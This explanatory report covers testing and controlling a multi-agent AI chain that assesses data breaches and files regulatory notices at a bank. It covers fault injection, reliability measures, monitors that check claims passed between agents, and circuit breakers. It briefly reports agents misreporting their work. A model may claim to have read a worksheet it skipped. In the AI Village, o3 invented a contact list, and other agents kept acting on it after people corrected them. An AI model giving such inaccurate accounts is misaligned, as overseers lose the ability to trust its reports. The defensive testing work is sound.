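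*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests using a sketch based on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to choose where to plant faults. It also recommends using a catalogue of 14 failure modes by Cemri and colleagues (2025) as a checklist. Both methods produce a list of faults to test. To plant one, the tester takes a correct output from an earlier run and alters it to match one of the failure modes.

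### Planting faults

In fault injection, the bank runs the same case twice, once normally and once with a fault at a single handoff, and compares the outcomes. Four faults cover much of what can go wrong:

| Fault | Example | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Swap a label | Change "health data" to "simple contact data" | A later agent or check rejects the label |
| Drop a field | Remove the number of people affected | The chain obtains the number or escalates the case |
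| Delay a message | Hold the label "major incident" for five hours | A person receives a warning before DORA's four hours run out |
| Supply an outdated rule | Give the legal duty agent the payment-incident rules that DORA replaced in 2025 | The agent checks the date and rejects the rules |

Language models can give different outputs for the same input, so the outcome can change even without a fault. Suppose the bank runs 200 cases twice without any fault and gets different outcomes in 6 of them, or 3%. When it swaps a label, the outcome changes in 130 cases, or 65%. The fault then accounts for roughly 62 of those 65 percentage points.

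These figures show how much damage a fault does, but not how often it occurs. If the classification agent makes this mistake in 2% of cases, it changes the outcome in 0.02 × 62% ≈ 1.2% of all cases. A missing field might change the outcome in 90% of the cases where it occurs, but occur in only one case in 10,000. Published mixes of faults cannot supply these frequencies for the bank's chain. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its mix on public GitHub reports about tools that agents use, and describes the result as a stress test, not a basis for certification.

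The bank should also record what happens at each handoff. In one experiment in *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), every run with a planted fault ended successfully, but in 97.2% of them an agent had accepted incorrect evidence. A second route had supplied the correct information. Checking only the final result would not have shown how much the system depended on that route.

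Some tools keep such records automatically. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes one that plants faults at handoffs, model calls and tool calls, and stores matching records of the normal and faulty runs. Users still have to compare the records. For breach notices, ordinary software can compare most of the form field by field, so a person only has to compare the free text.

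### What fault injection has found

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) defines the broadest set of faults, with 15 types. Some arise within an agent, such as lost information, invented facts or a wrong value in a tool call. Others arise between agents, such as confused roles, contradictory instructions or repeated messages. The researchers planted these faults by changing prompts, rewriting outputs or interfering with message delivery.

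They tested three existing systems, each with GPT-5 and with the weaker DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes code in a fixed sequence of steps. Table-Critic answers questions about tables and has a judge that sends faulty answers back for revision. In Camel, two agents work together on a simulated shopping site. To get the robustness score, they took the tasks a system solved without a fault and measured the share it still solved with one. The ranges in the table cover both models.

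| Planted fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Plan that cannot be carried out | 44–56% | Over 89% |
| Confused roles | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| Contradictory or vague task | At most 14% | 17–41% |
| Order to trust another agent, plus errors from that agent | 0% | 6–71% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that sending work back for revision protects against many faults that ruin a linear process, and they recommend checks between the steps. The two systems also did different tasks, which makes the comparison less clear than it looks in the table. The researchers ran each task only once per condition, so some tasks may have failed by chance rather than because of the fault.

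The last row shows a risk of upgrading to a better model. Table-Critic scored 71% with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6% with GPT-5, because GPT-5 more strictly followed the order to trust the other agent. If the severity agent has instructions to use whatever data type is in the record, a model that follows instructions better may question the data type less often.

Repeated and misdirected messages did little harm. MetaGPT scored above 93% on them because its software filters them out. Missing information was far more damaging in the larger study by Zhou and colleagues, which covered 100 tasks and three less powerful models. Of 15,882 faults that took effect, 80.2% ended in a failed task. When a message lost part of its content but remained readable, 76.2% of the resulting failures gave no immediate sign, compared with none of the failures that occurred when the final evidence arrived too late or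 not at all.

Zhou and colleagues could count a task as failed if the answer was right but the evidence for it was missing. This standard is strict, but it suits breach reports because the bank must be able to justify its decisions.

The effect of a lost message also depended on where it was lost. In 110 runs on administrative web tasks, an agent lost a tool's reply partway through. The system later obtained another table in 82 runs, and 74 of those 82 succeeded. All 28 runs without another table failed. When the loss occurred at the final handoff, none of the matched runs recovered. The bank should therefore plant the same fault at every handoff, because a result at one is a poor guide to the others.

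Two other tools produced similar results. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent set-ups ten times on each of 12 faults. On average, they passed about nine times in ten when a tool failed outright, but only four or five times in ten when it returned bad data. AgentChaos (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) alters the replies that agents receive from their language models. In tests on five agent systems, these faults lowered the success rate by up to about 50 percentage points. According to the project's summary, cut-off replies spread silently and were the hardest to diagnose, with an accuracy of 4.3%.

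Agents cope much better with an error message than with plausible but wrong content, such as an incorrect label. A test that contains only crashes and timeouts would therefore make the bank's chain look safer than it is.

Testing with deliberate failures is known as chaos engineering. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which applies it to agents, traces it to Netflix, where engineers caused failures in the company's running systems. The bank shouldn't test on its running system, because a planted fault could reach a regulator as a false report. The test system must have no connection to the authorities' portals.

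### Pairs of cases

Fault injection tests how the chain handles mistakes, but the bank also needs to know whether it notices the facts that matter in law. It can write pairs of cases that are identical except for one such fact:

| Case | First version | Second version | Should the outcome change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email with health data | Sent to a trusted payroll supplier that confirms deletion | Sent to strangers | Yes |
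| Stolen laptop, with a backup of the data | Strong encryption, key safe | Same encryption, key stolen too | Yes |
| Outage at a bank with two million clients, one other DORA threshold crossed | 99,000 clients affected | 101,000 clients affected | Yes |
| List of telephone extensions sent to the wrong people | File called "staff list" | File called "sickness cover" | No |

The outage pair works because DORA's standards set one threshold at more than 100,000 clients. The chain should get credit for a pair only if both outcomes are right. Otherwise, a chain that always files a notice would get half credit on every pair whose outcome should change. The last pair would show whether the classification agent relies on file names.

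A pair also makes mistakes easier to trace. If the chain treats the supplier and the strangers alike, the bank can follow the fact that distinguishes them through the handoffs and find where it disappeared. Pairs do not show how common such mistakes are, because the test's author chose which facts to vary.

### Past incidents and withheld filings

The bank can also replay old incidents and compare the chain's outcome with what its lawyers eventually decided. The agents must see only the evidence that existed at the time. An old case folder may contain the final notice or a letter from the regulator, and an agent that reads either can reach the right answer without doing the assessment. The legal duty agent also needs the law as it stood then.

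Old records contain only breaches that somebody noticed, so a replay cannot show whether the chain would find the ones people missed. The original decision may also have been wrong, so when the chain reaches a different one, a lawyer should review the case again before the bank counts the difference against the chain.

In a trial with withheld filings, the chain works on live events but cannot send anything, while staff handle the same events as usual. The trial uses the real mix of events, including their untidy files and odd timing. Staff must not see the chain's output before they decide, because automation bias could lead them to agree with it. The bank also has to review a random sample of the events that both the chain and staff closed without a notice, because comparing their decisions would not reveal breaches that both missed.

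The bank's legal duties still apply while the chain's filings are withheld. If the chain identifies a breach that the staff overlooked, the bank may already count as aware of it, and the 72-hour period may have started. Somebody therefore has to read the disagreements between the chain and the staff every day, not at the end of the trial.

Reid and colleagues recommend raising a system's exposure to possible harm in stages, and a trial fits this approach. The bank could start with invented cases, move on to replays and withheld filings, and then let the chain file notices that a person has approved.

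### Measuring reliability

Accuracy alone does not show whether a chain will behave the same way tomorrow. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, adapted ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields into twelve measures with four aims:

| Aim | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result, take similar steps and use similar resources |
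| Robustness | How much accuracy remains after technical faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches accuracy and separates right answers from wrong ones |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the harm could be |

To measure how consistent the results were, they ran each task five times. If p is the share of successful runs, the task scores (2p − 1)². Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so a chain that misses the same breach every time counts as perfectly consistent. The bank therefore has to read this measure together with accuracy.

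The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of runs with a violation and the average severity of those violations. A chain that did the most serious kind of harm in 1% of runs would still score 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall average and treat it as a separate requirement.

The paper first appeared in February 2026. The version for the International Conference on Machine Learning covers 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but not newer ones such as Claude Opus 5. It also corrects a mistake in how the earlier version calculated consistency, so a company should use the later formula.

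Over two years of new models, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on simulated customer service and barely any on general assistant tasks. Results remained inconsistent, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The models' stated confidence came to match their accuracy more closely, but on the assistant tasks it did not become noticeably better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. This limits how far a company can rely on an agent's confidence to decide which cases to escalate.

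Most models scored near the maximum on handling technical faults such as failed tool calls. *AgentCheck* also found that agents handled visible failures well. These scores are little evidence of how models handle wrong labels. Many models were still sensitive to reworded instructions. In a chain, an agent may word its summaries differently from case to case, so the bank should test each receiving agent on several wordings of the same handoff.

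Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum scores an agent must reach before it leaves its trial. They add that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision. They used two sets of tasks, neither about breach reports, and tested each with only one software set-up, so their method is more useful to the bank than their scores.

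### How many cases are enough

Suppose the bank wants to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its filings is wrong. If the true error rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no error in n independent cases would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 2,995. The bank therefore needs 2,995 test cases without an error, or roughly 3 divided by the error rate it wants to rule out. If it finds one error, it needs about 4,740 cases in total, and if it finds two, about 6,300.

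The chain in the earlier example would fail this test within a few cases, since 81% of its reports were false. The difficulty arises with a good chain. At about 247 filings a year, the bank would need twelve years to collect 2,995. Missed breaches are harder still, because only 50 reportable breaches occur in a year:

| Claim about missed breaches | Breaches needed, with none missed | Time at 50 a year |
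|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 20 | 59 | 14 months |
| Fewer than 1 in 100 | 299 | 6 years |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 60 years |

A three-month trial in which filings are withheld would include about 12 breaches. Even if the chain found all of them, its true miss rate could still be up to 22% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22).

A chain that meets the target can also fail the test. If its true error rate is 1 in 2,000, half the maximum allowed, it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 cases without an error.

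The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If the bank writes 50 stories and changes the names and numbers to make 60 versions of each, it has 3,000 cases but only 50 situations. The formula for the effective number of checkers gives a rough estimate of how many independent cases these are worth. With a correlation of 0.2 between versions of the same story, the estimate is 3,000 / (1 + 59 × 0.2) ≈ 234. If none of the cases produces an error, they support a limit of about 1.3%, not 0.1%.

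Where a step follows fixed rules, such as a deadline calculator or a DORA threshold, the bank can test it at every boundary value without collecting thousands of incidents. It still needs samples for the steps in which a language model reads files. For those steps, it may have to accept a weaker claim, such as fewer than 1 missed breach in 100, and keep human checkpoints where that is not good enough.

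### Invented cases and disputed answers

Inventing cases is the obvious way to add breaches to a test set, but a set with many breaches overstates the share of reports that would be correct in real use. If half the cases were reportable, about 98% of the example chain's reports would be correct, compared with 19% in the bank's real mix of events. The bank should measure the rates of missed breaches and false reports separately, then apply both to the real mix.

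Language models can write thousands of test cases cheaply, but they tend to put the important fact where it is easy to find. Few would put it on a second worksheet called "Q3 notes" unless asked. If the same model family writes the cases and runs the chain, the cases may also leave out the problems that the chain handles badly. A safer method is to start with real files and replace the personal data, keeping the merged cells and misleading names.

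Some test cases have no agreed answer. Two lawyers should judge each case separately, and the bank should record where they differ. If they disagree about 5% of the cases, an error rate of 0.1% across the whole set means little. The bank can keep the disputed cases, make escalation the right answer for them, and count any automatic decision as an error. Deleting them would make the results tidier but remove the cases that the chain most needs to escalate.

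### Faulty graders

Checking thousands of outcomes by hand is slow, so testers often use an answer key or another language model as a grader, but either can be wrong. τ-bench, one of the two test sets used by Rabanser and colleagues, originally had 50 airline tasks. Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found errors such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions in 24 of them. On the 26 sound tasks alone, the agents' accuracy was significantly higher, and their confidence matched their results better, since the faulty key had made correct agents look overconfident.

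A grader that is too lenient is more dangerous than one that is too strict, because it hides errors. If it detects only 70% of wrong filings, the bank needs about 4,280 cases (2,995 / 0.7) without a reported error to support the same claim. A grader that wrongly rejects 1% of correct filings reports about 30 false errors in 3,000 cases.

The bank can measure both rates by giving the grader filings that people have already checked, including some with planted mistakes. Jia and colleagues similarly checked GPT-5, which labelled how the agents in their study responded to faults. Its agreement with human labels scored 0.94, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Like a verifier, the grader should also receive the original file.

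Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, uses the title term for cases where measures look normal while a system is failing, and classifies 53% of 36 public incidents this way. One independent researcher assembled this small collection, so the percentage can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

### Retesting after a change

Test results apply only to the version of the chain that the bank tested. A new model, a revised prompt or an updated search tool can change how agents respond to one another, as the difference between GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 in Table-Critic shows. The bank should keep using the same model version if its supplier allows this. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time, because the databases and tools around an agent change even if the agent doesn't.

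A retest can reuse the old cases. If the bank runs 3,000 cases through the old and new versions of the chain and 40 outcomes differ, its lawyers can concentrate on those 40. They should still sample the rest, because both versions may be wrong in the same way. If developers repeatedly correct the chain using the same cases, it will improve more on those cases than on new ones, so the bank should keep some cases that the developers never see.

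The answer key has to change when the law does. If the Digital Omnibus raises the threshold for notifying the authority, a correctly updated chain would fail under the old key and an outdated one would pass. The bank can prepare by recording which legal provision each answer depends on. It should also add pairs of test cases in which the same breach occurs just before and just after the new rule takes effect, with the right answers based on the law's transitional provisions.

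## Stopping an error in operation and correcting its effects

After 14 months of testing, the bank could at best claim that its chain misses fewer than 1 breach in 20, so it has to expect errors in operation. Some controls can stop an error before a notice leaves the bank or a case closes. The bank also needs records that show which decisions to correct when an error gets through.

### Handoffs that carry evidence

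A typed handoff is a form with fixed fields, which ordinary software checks before the next agent starts. In their August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues rank such handoffs among the most effective ways to prevent cascades. In their example, an office assistant passes on a contractor's travel request as plain text. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. With a typed handoff, the software would have stopped the booking because the field for the departure airport was empty.

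The sick-leave label was wrong, not missing, so the bank's form also needs fields for the evidence behind it:

| Field | Value | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|
| Data type | Simple contact data 70%, health data 30% | Classification agent |
| Worksheets in the file | 2 | File-reading software |
| Worksheets passed to the agent | 1 | File-reading software |
| Origin | Absence register | Mail-monitoring software |
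| Original file | Link | Mail-monitoring software |

With these fields, a rule that compares the worksheet counts can hold the case. Software should fill in the counts, because a language model may report that it has read both worksheets when it has read only one.

Reid and colleagues recommend five other controls against cascades: using a fixed workflow where the task does not need an autonomous agent, choosing different models for different steps, checking the final output against the original task, looking for implausible values at each handoff, and saving checkpoints to which the company can return. They cite a study by Barrak of a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure and later agents corrected few of the mistakes. Reid and colleagues drew on other people's findings and did not test the controls themselves. For the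 bank, checkpoints are useful only until the filing agent submits a notice, because restoring an earlier version of the case record does not recall an email.

### Limits on automatic action

A circuit breaker halts automatic processing when a measured signal passes a set limit. The bank's chain files about 247 notices a year, or λ = 0.68 a day. If the notices are independent, the chance of at least five in one day is

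1 − e^(−λ) · (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24) ≈ 0.07%

A breaker that stops automatic filing at the fifth notice would therefore trip by chance about once in four years. One that stops it at the fourth would trip almost twice a year. If a faulty update made the classification agent label every HR file as health data, the first breaker would let four false notices out and hold the rest. Real breaches can also come in clusters, for example when one attack affects several departments, so a breaker will sometimes stop correct notices.

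The number of filings is a poor indicator of missed breaches. About 199 of the 247 notices are false, so if the chain stopped recognising real breaches, filings would fall only from about 20 to 16 a month, which the bank would probably take for normal variation. The bank could instead run ten files with known labels through the classification agent every night, without a connection to any authority, and stop closing cases automatically if the agent gets one wrong. If an update made the agent mislabel 30% of such files, this check would have a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of revealing the problem on the first night. The files must be ones that the agent has always labelled correctly, because otherwise an ordinary error rate of 5% per file would make the check fail on 40% of nights.

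A cap on automatic notices applies even when every signal looks normal. The bank might allow three a day and require a person's approval for any more, which would be needed on about two days a year. A notice to 40,000 customers counts as one notice, so the bank should also cap the number of recipients, perhaps at 500. The false letter about the "sickness cover" list would have needed approval if the list had more than 500 names.

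### The last steps before submission

During a holding period, a finished notice waits for a set time and anyone responsible can cancel it. The wait is useful only if new information can arrive during it, for example if triage withdraws its confirmation or an employee reads the draft. If nobody has cancelled the notice when the time runs out, the software should send it, because a notice should be withheld only for a reason, not because it was overlooked. The GDPR's 72 hours are only an outer limit, so the bank could not justify holding every notice for 60 hours.

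Duplicate filings often come from retries. Suppose a regulator's portal accepts a notice but the connection fails before it returns a receipt. The filing agent gets an error and submits the notice again. The bank can prevent this by giving each submission a key made up of the incident number, the authority, the stage of the report and the version, and refusing to send the same key twice. A key based only on the sender, date and type of breach could block the notice of a second breach of the same type on the same day.

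The filing agent must also choose the right recipient. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of connected products to report serious incidents through a single platform. Mondaq's *It's LIVE* (2026) warns that even on this platform, a manufacturer that selects the wrong national response team may have to resubmit the notice.

Routing can also fail earlier in the chain. A simple orchestrator that closes every case not labelled "personal data" will close cases whose label is blank, misspelled or added later by a developer. A safer routing table closes a case only if its label explicitly allows it and sends every other case to a person, with the legal deadline displayed. If nobody responds, the software should call someone else.

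The table shows what these controls might cost the bank in time, assuming that someone is on call.

| Control | Delay in an ordinary case | Extra delay when it intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Typed handoff | Seconds | 2 hours to read the file |
| Circuit breaker | None | 1 hour to find the cause or switch to manual work |
| Cap on filings | None | 2 hours for approval |
| Holding period | 6 hours | Up to 2 hours to settle an objection |
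| Duplicate check | Seconds | 30 minutes to ask the authority |
| Default for failed routing | None | 2 hours to assign the case |

If every control intervened in the same case, the total would be 15.5 hours, or about a fifth of the 72 hours. If no one is on call, a breaker that trips at six on Friday evening holds its cases for 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning. DORA's four-hour limit is shorter than the six-hour holding period, so the bank would have to send those initial notices without holding them.

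### Counting what is missing

These controls act only on cases that the chain is processing. If an event never enters the chain, or disappears between two agents, there is no handoff to check and no notice to hold. The bank can detect missing events by comparing the number of events recorded with the number of cases decided or still open. If the monitoring software recorded 27 events on Tuesday, and the chain filed one notice, closed 24 cases and left one open, one event is missing. Software can identify it by comparing the events' ID numbers.

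Two banks paid heavily for gaps of this kind in conventional software. Australian banks must report cash transactions of A$10,000 or more to AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence agency. In November 2012, Commonwealth Bank of Australia began using a new transaction code for some deposits at its cash machines, but nobody added it to the codes the reporting software searched for. According to AUSTRAC, the bank failed to submit 53,506 reports on time between then and September 2015. Those reports covered about A$625 million and roughly 95% of the reportable transactions at the machines. In 2018 the bank agreed to pay a A$700 million penalty, which also covered other failings, such as poor monitoring of accounts and late reports of suspicious transactions.

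The reporting software worked as its builders had specified, but it ignored unknown codes by default, so about 50 reports a day were missing. A daily comparison of large cash deposits with submitted reports would have exposed the gap almost at once if the deposits were counted from the machines' own records. A count based on the reporting software's list of codes would have omitted the same deposits.

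Metro Bank's error affected monitoring instead of reporting. The bank automated its checks for financial crime in June 2016. Because of an error in the data feed, the system did not monitor transactions made on the day a customer opened an account, or any later ones until the bank updated the account record. The FCA found that the bank had failed to monitor more than 60 million transactions, worth over £51 billion, between June 2016 and December 2020. Junior staff raised concerns about missing data in 2017 and 2018, but the bank did not fix the feed until July 2019. It had no consistent check that all relevant transactions were reaching the system until December 2020. The FCA fined the bank £16.7 million in 2024.

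A counting check takes minutes and delays no filing, but it can't find a wrong decision. The sick-leave email entered the chain and left it with a decision in the register, so the totals would agree. The bank can catch some of these errors by also counting categories. If HR's records show that 30 of the files involved in last month's events came from the absence register, but the chain labelled only 4 of them as health data, someone should read the other 26.

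### Tracking claims between agents

The message-tracking layer that Xie and colleagues built is software that sits between agents and examines each message before delivery. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits the message into single claims.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with a graph of claims that the layer has already confirmed. Claims that follow from the graph pass, and claims that contradict it do not.
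3. The layer treats all other claims as uncertain. Depending on the mode, it either checks them against outside evidence or forwards them with a warning.
4. If the layer finds a false claim, it returns the message to the sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a new version. After a set number of failed attempts, it removes the claim and delivers the rest.

Xie and colleagues inserted false claims into three systems of agents and measured how often the final result was free of them:

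| Mode | Uncertain claims checked | Final result free of the claim | Time per usable result | Tokens (word fragments) processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | None | 89% | 150 seconds | 21,000 |
| Balanced | Those from agents that combine results or decide | 93% | 180 seconds | 31,000 |
| Strict | All | 94% | 218 seconds | 58,000 |

When agents only reviewed their own messages, just 32% of runs produced a result free of the claim. In a separate test without any protection, the figure was 2%, and a run took 41 seconds and used about 7,400 tokens. Compared with that test, the strict mode costs roughly eight times as much to run but adds only about three minutes.

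The paper's claim that the layer prevents final spread in "at least 89%" of runs refers to the average for the weakest mode, and some individual settings did worse. In LangGraph, the speed mode stopped only 58% of false claims presented as company policy, and even the strict mode stopped only 77% of those presented as urgent security fixes.

Most of the layer's protection came from blocking false claims. When Xie and colleagues kept detection on but disabled the step that returns or removes false claims, the layer protected only 3% of runs and still used 35,000 tokens. A company that only logs warnings about its agents' messages should expect little protection.

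The layer would be less effective in the sick-leave case. The label "simple contact data" neither follows from nor contradicts earlier claims, so the speed mode would forward it with a warning. The strict mode would check it, but could reject it only with access to the spreadsheet. If a poor check confirmed the label, a later message that correctly mentioned health data would contradict the graph, and the layer would block the correction. The rule for repeated failures also needs changing, because the bank should not send a breach notice with a legally required claim removed.

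### Finding the faulty step

Once the bank discovers a wrong decision, it has to identify the agent that caused it, or it may repair the wrong one. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can identify the responsible agent and step from logs. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. In each log, people marked the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. The best method for identifying the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for identifying the exact step was right in 14.2%.

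Newer methods are better at finding the faulty step. In *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025), West, Weng and colleagues had a model propose a correction for a suspected step and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. This raised the share of correctly identified steps from 16.7% to 47.5% on the benchmark's automatically generated systems, and from 12.1% to 29.3% on its more complex, hand-built ones. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may be more accurate. But a method that misses the faulty step this often can only suggest where an investigator should look first.

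The bank has an easier task, because its five agents run in a known order and the record shows what each received. It can also test a suspected cause by replacing "simple contact data" with "health data" and rerunning the later steps. If this produces two notices instead of none, the original label caused the notices to be missed. An investigator can repeat the test for each handoff.

Reid and colleagues describe three ways attribution can fail. The record may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to identify even in a complete record, or there may be no decisive step because the harm arose from several reasonable actions together. Better logs help with the first two. In the third case, they conclude, a company can attribute the failure only to the participating agents as a group. Their power grid example, in which two agents understood "stable" differently, may belong to this third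 type.

### Tracing and reopening cases

After a company finds the faulty agent, it still has to repair the cases that the agent affected. In the sick-leave example, the wrong label also went into the bank's catalogue of files, where it led to eight more wrong assessments. The bank should first correct or block the catalogue entry and stop the agents that use it, so that no new cases go wrong during the repair. Reid and colleagues warn that stopping one agent may not stop the other agents it started, so a stop command has to reach them too.

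Next, the bank needs a list of every decision that used the label. A text search for "simple contact data" would return thousands of correct cases and miss any in which an agent had reworded the label as "low-risk staff details". If each handoff has its own number and each agent records the numbers it received, a database query can follow the label from the catalogue to all nine assessments and to the monthly report for the board. If the bank kept only the messages, it could still reconstruct the path from them. Xie and colleagues designed their layer to work on old logs for this purpose, but their evaluation covered only live use.

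The bank then has to look for other files with the same problem. If the classification agent skipped the second worksheet once, it may have done so with every spreadsheet since its last update. The bank should reassess the original files with a corrected agent, since the old one would probably produce the same labels.

Agents' stored memories need correction as well, and telling the agents about the mistake may not be enough. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents share files and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

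Early correction leaves less to repair. In an experiment by Xie and colleagues, an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated messages preceded a correction at the second step, and 3.9 rounds preceded one at the sixth. This is partly because a later correction leaves more time for such messages to accumulate, but the company may have to find and undo each one.

### Correcting a report

Article 33(4) of the GDPR allows a company that does not have all the information to provide it in phases, without undue further delay. The bank can therefore report on time that an email with employee data went to the wrong people, state that it is still examining the second worksheet, and add the details later. This also gives the bank a practical safe default if the 72 hours are about to run out and the agents still disagree. It can send a short, accurate notice instead of a complete one that may be wrong.

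Other rules provide for updates in different ways:

| Rule | How a company adds or corrects information |
|---|---|
| NIS2 | The 72-hour notification updates the early warning, and a final report follows |
| DORA | Intermediate and final reports update the first notice, and the template has an option to reclassify a major incident as non-major |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | The company states what it does not yet know and files an amendment within four business days of determining it |
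| Cyber Resilience Act | A fuller notification follows within 72 hours and a final report within a month after that, with an intermediate report on request |

Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* says that severe incidents under the Cyber Resilience Act require an early warning within 24 hours. The filing agent must link each update to the original report, or the authority may treat a correction as a second incident.

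These provisions help much less with a missed report. Suppose the bank discovers the sick-leave mistake after six months. It knew on the first day that personal data had reached the wrong people and only misjudged the risk, so it would struggle to argue that the 72 hours begin with the discovery. Article 33 requires a late notice to give reasons for the delay. DORA's four-hour limit, by contrast, starts when the bank reclassifies an old incident as major. If the bank reassesses hundreds of old cases overnight, several of these deadlines could start at once, so it should have staff ready before it begins.

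Correcting an error does not undo all of its effects. An employee who receives notice six months late has lost the chance to ask the recipients to delete the email before they forward it. A bank can amend a Form 8-K, but investors may already have traded on the first version, which stays public. Commonwealth Bank eventually submitted its missing reports, but investigators had gone months or years without them. Evidence can also disappear. If a bank deletes its mail logs after 90 days, it may never establish who opened the attachment.

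### When several systems contribute

A company may also have to report the failure of the AI system itself. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. According to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. This duty will not apply to most breach-assessment agents because they are not high-risk.

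Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that each incident comes from one system and one event. They point to Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose without an agreement between sellers. They want the guidance to cover harm from interactions between systems and harm that builds up over several events. They also want outsiders and whistleblowers to have a way to report incidents.

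The Act's wording partly answers this criticism. The definition reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to serious harm. If a high-risk classification agent mislabeled something and a later agent caused harm by acting on that label, the first agent's provider would not be exempt from the duty to report just because another system acted last.

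The criticism is stronger where no single system malfunctioned. The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. In the power grid example, each agent's output was reasonable given its instructions, so both providers might find no deviation to report. If the agents come from five providers, each may also see only its own logs and conclude that another system was responsible. The company that connected the agents has the full record, but the Act places the main reporting duty on providers. A company that uses a high-risk system must still inform the provider and the authorities if it identifies a serious incident.

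The final guidance could still change this. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* listed the text as a draft in August 2026, and no final version appears to have been published since. The Commission has time to revise it, because the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed this reporting duty along with the other duties for high-risk systems.
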